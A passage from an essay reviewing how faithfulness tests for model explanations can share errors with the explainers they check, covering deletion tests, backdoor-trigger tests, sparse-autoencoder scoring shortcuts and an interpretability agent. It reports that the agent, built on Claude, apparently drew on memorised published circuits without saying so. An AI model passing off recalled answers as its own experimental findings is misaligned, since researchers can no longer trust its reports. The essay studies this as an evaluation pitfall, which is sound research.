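| Both report a cue that the model uses | 720 | 720 |
| Both report a cue that the model ignores | 30 | 100 |
| Chance that the model relies on a cue both report | 96% | 88% |
| Cues on which explainer and validator agree | 70% | 77% |

Both methods are at least as accurate in the last column as in the one before. But of the cues the model ignores, the share that both methods report as used rises from 3% to 10%, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the model relies on a cue.

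The model relies on 90% of the cues that the validator reports, so 88% is slightly worse than the validator does alone. With the shared artefact, the explainer agrees with all of the validator's false alarms but with only 80% of its correct reports, so its agreement is weak evidence against reliance.

The bottom row shows what happens when researchers use the validator to grade the explainer. The explainer is right about 75% of the cues in both columns, but it looks less accurate than it is when the validator's errors are independent and more accurate when they share errors. If researchers compared two equally accurate explainers, the one that shared the validator's artefact would score higher.

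The researchers can't detect shared errors from the counts. An explainer that reported 89% of the used cues and 21% of the ignored ones, with errors independent of the validator's, would agree and disagree with the validator as often as the explainer in the last column. To tell the two cases apart, the researchers need to know how the validator and the explainer work, or test some cues in another way.

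### The same operation on both sides

To evaluate a ranking of words by importance, researchers often delete the top-ranked words and measure how far the probability of the model's answer falls. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that this test is itself an attribution method. If the researcher deletes just one word, the test is identical to *leave-one-out*, an attribution method that scores each word by the effect of deleting it.

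They compared three explainers on a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with other words that would fit the sentence. HEDGE replaces the rest of the sentence with meaningless padding and measures how strongly the remaining words favour the prediction. Higher scores are better in every column below.

| Explainer | Test deletes important words | Test replaces important words | Test pads unimportant words |
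|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each of the three explainers scores best on the test that most resembles its own procedure, and a second way of calculating the scores ranked the same explainer first on each test. A developer could therefore make any of the three look best by choosing the test. The misleading direction that a patching-based search found in GPT-2 would have a similar advantage in a patching test.

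The error that the test and the explanation method share may be large. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects security flaws in code. Deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest lowered the network's score by 72%, and so did deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest. Deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%. Much of each fall may therefore come from damage to the code rather than the loss of important words. An explanation method that works by deleting words would record this damage as importance, and a deletion test would confirm it.

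One way to reduce the artefact is to train the model on images with parts deleted. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do this with one patch deleted per image, then check whether deleting the highest-scoring patches lowers the output most. The test and the explanation method still both use deletion, but the resulting images are no longer unlike those the model was trained on. The drawback is that the test uses an altered model.

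One test by He and colleagues avoids deletion. They train a trained network further to add a backdoor, so that a small trigger pattern makes it choose a particular label, and save copies of the network as it learns. As the trigger becomes more effective, a good explainer should highlight more of it. In one example, the correlation between the trigger's effectiveness and how much of it the explainer highlighted was 0.979 for gradient maps and 0.607 for LIME.

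This test is less likely to share an explainer's errors, but a high correlation doesn't show whether the explainer highlights most of the trigger or only a little of it.

### Scores that an explainer can optimise

An explainer can also search directly for the explanation that scores best. A deletion test uses only the explainer's ranking of the features, so for an image cut into 49 patches, an explanation amounts to one of 49! possible orders. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, search for the best order. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable, so their method, TRACE, repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and tends to keep the swaps that improve the score.

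Their main score combines two tests. An order scores well if the probability of the predicted class stays high when the least important patches are deleted first and falls quickly when the most important are deleted first. On ResNet-18, TRACE scored 31.7. The best of eight established explainers, Grad-CAM, scored 16.2, and the plain gradient scored 11.5. TRACE also beat all eight on five other networks, whether the researchers filled the deleted patches with zeros, the average colour or a blur.

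The order with the best score isn't always a good explanation. When Wang and Wang optimised only for a fast fall in probability, the resulting order did very badly on the reverse test, because deleting the patches it ranked as *least* important also made the probability fall quickly. With small patches, the search seems to have found deletions that made the image unfamiliar to the network, whereas with 16 large patches it deleted meaningful parts of the object. Wang and Wang therefore recommend large patches and a score that doesn't rely on the fast fall alone.

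Cai and colleagues see this work as a warning that an explainer can optimise a deletion score without reflecting how the model behaves. Wang and Wang defend TRACE as a faithful account of what deletion does to a prediction, but also ask whether people want the explanation that maximises a given score.

They also find circular reasoning in how researchers validate the scores. For example, the fill colour strongly affects the deletion scores of gradient maps but has much less effect on those of Grad-CAM, so a researcher who studied only Grad-CAM could conclude that the colour hardly matters. The check behind ROAD, which compared how two orders of removal ranked a set of explainers, has the same weakness.

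### Tests that follow the explanation

In ROAR, the explainer's scores determine which pixels the researcher removes. Many other tests depend on the explanation in a similar way. Shanklin and colleagues write eight common measures of faithfulness in the same notation, and in six of them the explanation determines which features the researcher changes.

The other two make changes that don't depend on the explanation. *Infidelity* makes random changes to the input and measures the squared difference between the actual effect and the effect predicted from the explainer's scores. *Faithfulness correlation* removes random groups of features and checks whether groups with higher total scores have larger effects.

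A validator that tests only the cues the explainer names will repeat the explainer's omissions. In the example with 2,000 cues, the explainer misses 200 that the model uses. If the validator never tests them, the two methods are counted as agreeing that the model doesn't use them. Neither method then reports 900 of the cues, and the model relies on 200 of those (22%). If the validator tested every cue and its errors were independent of the explainer's, the model would rely on 20 of 650 unreported cues (3%). Researchers can prevent this problem by choosing in advance which cues to test, including some that the explainer may not name.

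### Answer keys taken from earlier explanations

Some answer keys are themselves explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong with such keys in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, and gave it the components of six circuits that other researchers had already analysed. The agent ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then matched each description to one of the published ones.

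The agent often agreed with the published roles, and so did a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once and ran no experiments of its own.

But a published role may be wrong. Earlier work had described one attention head in the language model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This casts doubt on the label but doesn't refute it, because the label came from a study of the task with Mary and John, where the head may behave differently.

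The agent may also have memorized the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the task with Mary and John, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiment. GPT-5 showed signs of having memorized the circuit too. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, because both models may have learned from the same paper. If that paper were wrong about a head, the agent, the judge and the answer key could all repeat the mistake.

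Nobody would have noticed from the agent's work that Claude knew the published findings. Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its descriptions avoided the paper's terms, and its answers weren't perfect.

To test whether Claude used the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed scrambled data into them. Accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% of the data was scrambled, so Claude can't have relied on memory alone. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude was relying on memory or because it could still see the pattern.

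Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The test scores groupings from −1 to 1. For GPT-2's circuit for the names task, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The test can't check the agent's descriptions, though, so an agent could group the heads correctly and still be wrong about what they do.

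An explainer and an answer key can also agree on an error because both reflect what people expect the model to rely on. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a text. When they replaced each question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. People asked to mark the important parts of the input would surely mark the question, and a language model asked to explain the answer would probably cite it too. They would agree even where the model had made little use of the question.

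In Matton and colleagues' comparison of effects with mentions, GPT-4o helped to run the test and was also one of the models under test. The researchers measured the effects by running the models, so GPT-4o couldn't simply approve its own explanations. But if it overlooked a concept when it listed the concepts, that concept would be missing from both the effects and the mentions, and the omission wouldn't lower the score. Shared errors are a greater risk when a judge decides from the written reasoning whether a hint mattered, as in Young's hint tests.

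### Scores that barely depend on the explanation

A test can also contain clues that reveal the right answer to someone who hasn't read the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found such clues in tests of *sparse autoencoders*. These tools split a language model's activations into many features, each meant to respond to one kind of text. A language model writes a short explanation of each feature. In a test called *fuzzing*, another language model reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

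Neuronpedia, a public website, stores many of these tests. Most of the passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, with the strongest response on the ninth token. The software therefore nearly always marks the ninth token in these passages and almost never in the others. Chen scored a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations and 0.5 for guessing.

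The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. This required an assumption about where the software places marks in passages that don't activate the feature. A rule that uses only the number of marks doesn't depend on this assumption, and it still scored 0.969.

These results don't show that the language models used the shortcut. In a smaller set of 50 features, the position of the marks conflicted with the right answer in only 16 passages per model, and the models rarely followed the position.

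Chen then checked whether the clue changes which features seem to have the best explanations. A commercial model called Jev predicted each feature's activity from its explanation, once on the stored passages and once on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. The average score for 49 features fell from 0.478 to 0.331, though the passages also differed in length and in how many activated the feature. The features ranked fairly similarly in the two tests, with a correlation of 0.732.

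Chen used a criterion fixed before the analysis and concluded that the test had not shown harm to the rankings. The test covered one scoring model and 49 features, and Chen didn't check whether it could detect a ranking known to be distorted. The rankings could therefore still be moderately distorted, but the shortcut rule's large advantage isn't evidence that they are.

The passages cut at random points also allow a more convincing test of whether the score depends on the explanation. When Chen gave each feature another feature's explanation, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013.

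A test is also less independent of the explainer when the two share data. In delphi, an open software package for these tests, the model that writes the explanation has already seen 10 of the 50 test passages. Narrow training can similarly help an explainer when the behaviour it plants is used as the answer key, if the training leaves traces of that behaviour in unrelated text.

In the extreme case, the explanation has no effect on the test result. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations by using them to predict the model's outputs, and they warn against one tempting way to do this with SHAP. Suppose a researcher predicts the output for a new input by adding up the SHAP scores for each similar input and averaging the totals. Those totals depend only on the model's predictions, regardless of how SHAP divides the credit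 among features. Scores of 0.3 and 0.1 have the same total as invented scores of −1.0 and 1.4, so both sets give the same prediction. The test therefore shows only whether similar inputs have similar outputs.

### When deletion is the right test

Someone who uses deletion tests could reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply if an explanation is only a claim about what happens when a feature is deleted, because deleting the feature is then the right way to check it. Leave-one-out rightly wins the deletion test in Ju and colleagues' comparison, because it predicts the effects of deletion better than the other two methods. Even the grey square is not an artefact if the claim is about what the model does when someone covers part of the image in grey.

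I think this reply is correct, but it narrows what the test can show. Agreement then measures how accurately the explainer estimates the effects of deletion, not whether the model relies on the feature under other changes, such as replacing one hospital's marker with another's. The test supports the claim that covering a region with grey lowers the predicted probability, but claiming that the model diagnoses the disease from that region requires more evidence.

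The test is also less informative if the explainer has already made the same deletions, because repeating them mainly checks the code. It is more useful when the explainer uses less compute to estimate what the validator measures. For example, the test can check how well a gradient map, which takes one backward pass, predicts the effects of 49 separate deletions.

Shanklin and colleagues show how to state the narrower claim precisely. Each measure depends on choices about which inputs to compare, which change in the output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't settle these choices, because the exact claim in an explanation is often unspecified.

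Two common measures illustrate this. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's output falls when the researcher deletes the features an explanation names, and a large fall is good. *Sufficiency* is how far the output falls when the researcher keeps only those features, and a small fall is good. Suppose an image contains cues A and B, and an explanation names only A.

| Model computes | Fall when A is deleted | Fall when only A is kept |
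|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| A and B | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

The two measures give opposite results on each model, and both are correct. A was enough to produce the "or" model's output and necessary for the "and" model's output. The explanation didn't specify whether A was sufficient or necessary.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, what an explanation is about, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves can all give reasons for choosing one measure. They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the factors, then reporting the factors with the largest shares.

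The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified, not someone with an excellent record.

Interactions between factors are harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

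This notice would get a perfect score from a validator that also used Shapley values, but would fail one that corrected a single factor at a time. Shanklin and colleagues don't endorse correcting one factor at a time as a general rule, because when two factors are redundant, that method would report neither.

The test and the explainer can therefore use the same operation if there is a reason for it that doesn't depend on the explainer. Shapley values would be the right test if "principal reasons" meant the factors with the largest shares of the difference, but the American rules don't require that reading. A developer who chooses the padding test because HEDGE scores best on it has no independent reason for using it.

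### Testing the tests

Researchers can check a measure of faithfulness by applying it to explanations whose relative quality they already know. Selbæk and Hammer create such explanations by damaging intact ones. Each explanation is a set of curves, one per feature, showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. They shuffle the values along a curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. They also add increasing amounts of noise. A good measure should score the intact curves higher than the damaged ones.

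Of the six measures tested, infidelity failed when the curves were shuffled, and complexity and sparseness scored damaged explanations better than intact ones. The last two failures aren't surprising, because complexity and sparseness measure only how widely an explanation spreads importance over the features. They don't use the model's outputs, so they can't show whether the explanation is true.

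Selbæk and Hammer propose scoring an explanation by reading a value off each curve, adding up the values, and checking how well the sum predicts the model's output on new data. Because they don't fit any weights, a flexible predictor can't make up for a poor explanation. SHAP and LIME don't produce curves directly, so the researchers smooth those methods' scores into curves. As a control, they apply the same smoothing to the model's outputs, without any explanation, and the resulting curves predict worse than those from every explanation method.

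A measure that detects random damage to an explanation can still miss a more systematic error. Janzing and colleagues describe a model that uses *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, where the two are always equal. If an explanation wrongly attaches the curve for *x*₁ to *x*₂, its curves still add up to the same value as the true explanation's for each input in the data, so both explanations get the same score.

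Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of explanations by editing what a language model treats as fact. One version of the model treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites her work as a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A faithfulness measure's *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score.

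None of the popular measures tested on two models and four tasks scored above 0.5 in every combination. The most reliable one, which rewords the reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations. The filler-token measure, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen 2.5 on fact-checking but only 0.280 for Gemma 2.

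Those figures are for versions of the measures that use changes in the answer's probability. When the filler tokens measure gives a yes-or-no verdict instead, as in Zaman and Srivastava's study of hints, its score for Qwen on fact-checking drops from 0.824 to 0.008. This is because it usually gave both explanations the same verdict, and a tie counts as a failure, not because it rated the unfaithful explanations higher. Choosing each verdict by coin toss would score 0.25, so 0.5 is the wrong baseline for yes-or-no measures.

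The answer key also needs checking here, because an edit may not work. In the main experiments, the researchers stated the new facts in the prompt, then checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but on an analogy task this held for less than half of the pairs. The two highest scores in the main results, 0.939 and 0.898, come from the analogy task, so they are poor evidence that the measure works. Even a successful check shows only that the edit made an explanation more predictable, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

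### Questions that expose a harmful dependence

A reader who wants to know whether a test and an explainer agree for the wrong reasons can ask about the details of the test:

- *Could the validator have contradicted the explainer?* The researcher should be able to describe a result that would have done so. If an explainer computes Shapley values exactly, no validator that computes the same values can contradict it.
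- *Did the researcher fix the validator's result before seeing the explanation?* DeGrave and colleagues could have swapped the X-ray markers without making a heat map. In ROAR, the researcher can't remove any pixels until the explainer has ranked them.
- *Does the score fall when the explanation is wrong?* Giving each case the explanation of another, as Chen did, is a cheap way to find out.
- *How well does a rule do that never reads the explanation?* If it matches the explainer's score, the score is no evidence for the explanation.
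- *Does the explainer still do well when the validator changes the input in another way?* If it does well only under deletion, the researcher should claim only that it predicts the effects of deletion.
- *Could the explainer or the judge have learned the answer elsewhere?* A newly trained network with an unpublished circuit is safer than GPT-2, whose circuits are in many papers.

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A researcher could cover each patch of an image with grey in turn, record the results, and then run an explainer that also uses grey squares. Recording the results first would prevent the researcher from adjusting them to suit the explanation, but with both methods the researcher would still mistake the network's reaction to grey for reliance on what the grey covered.
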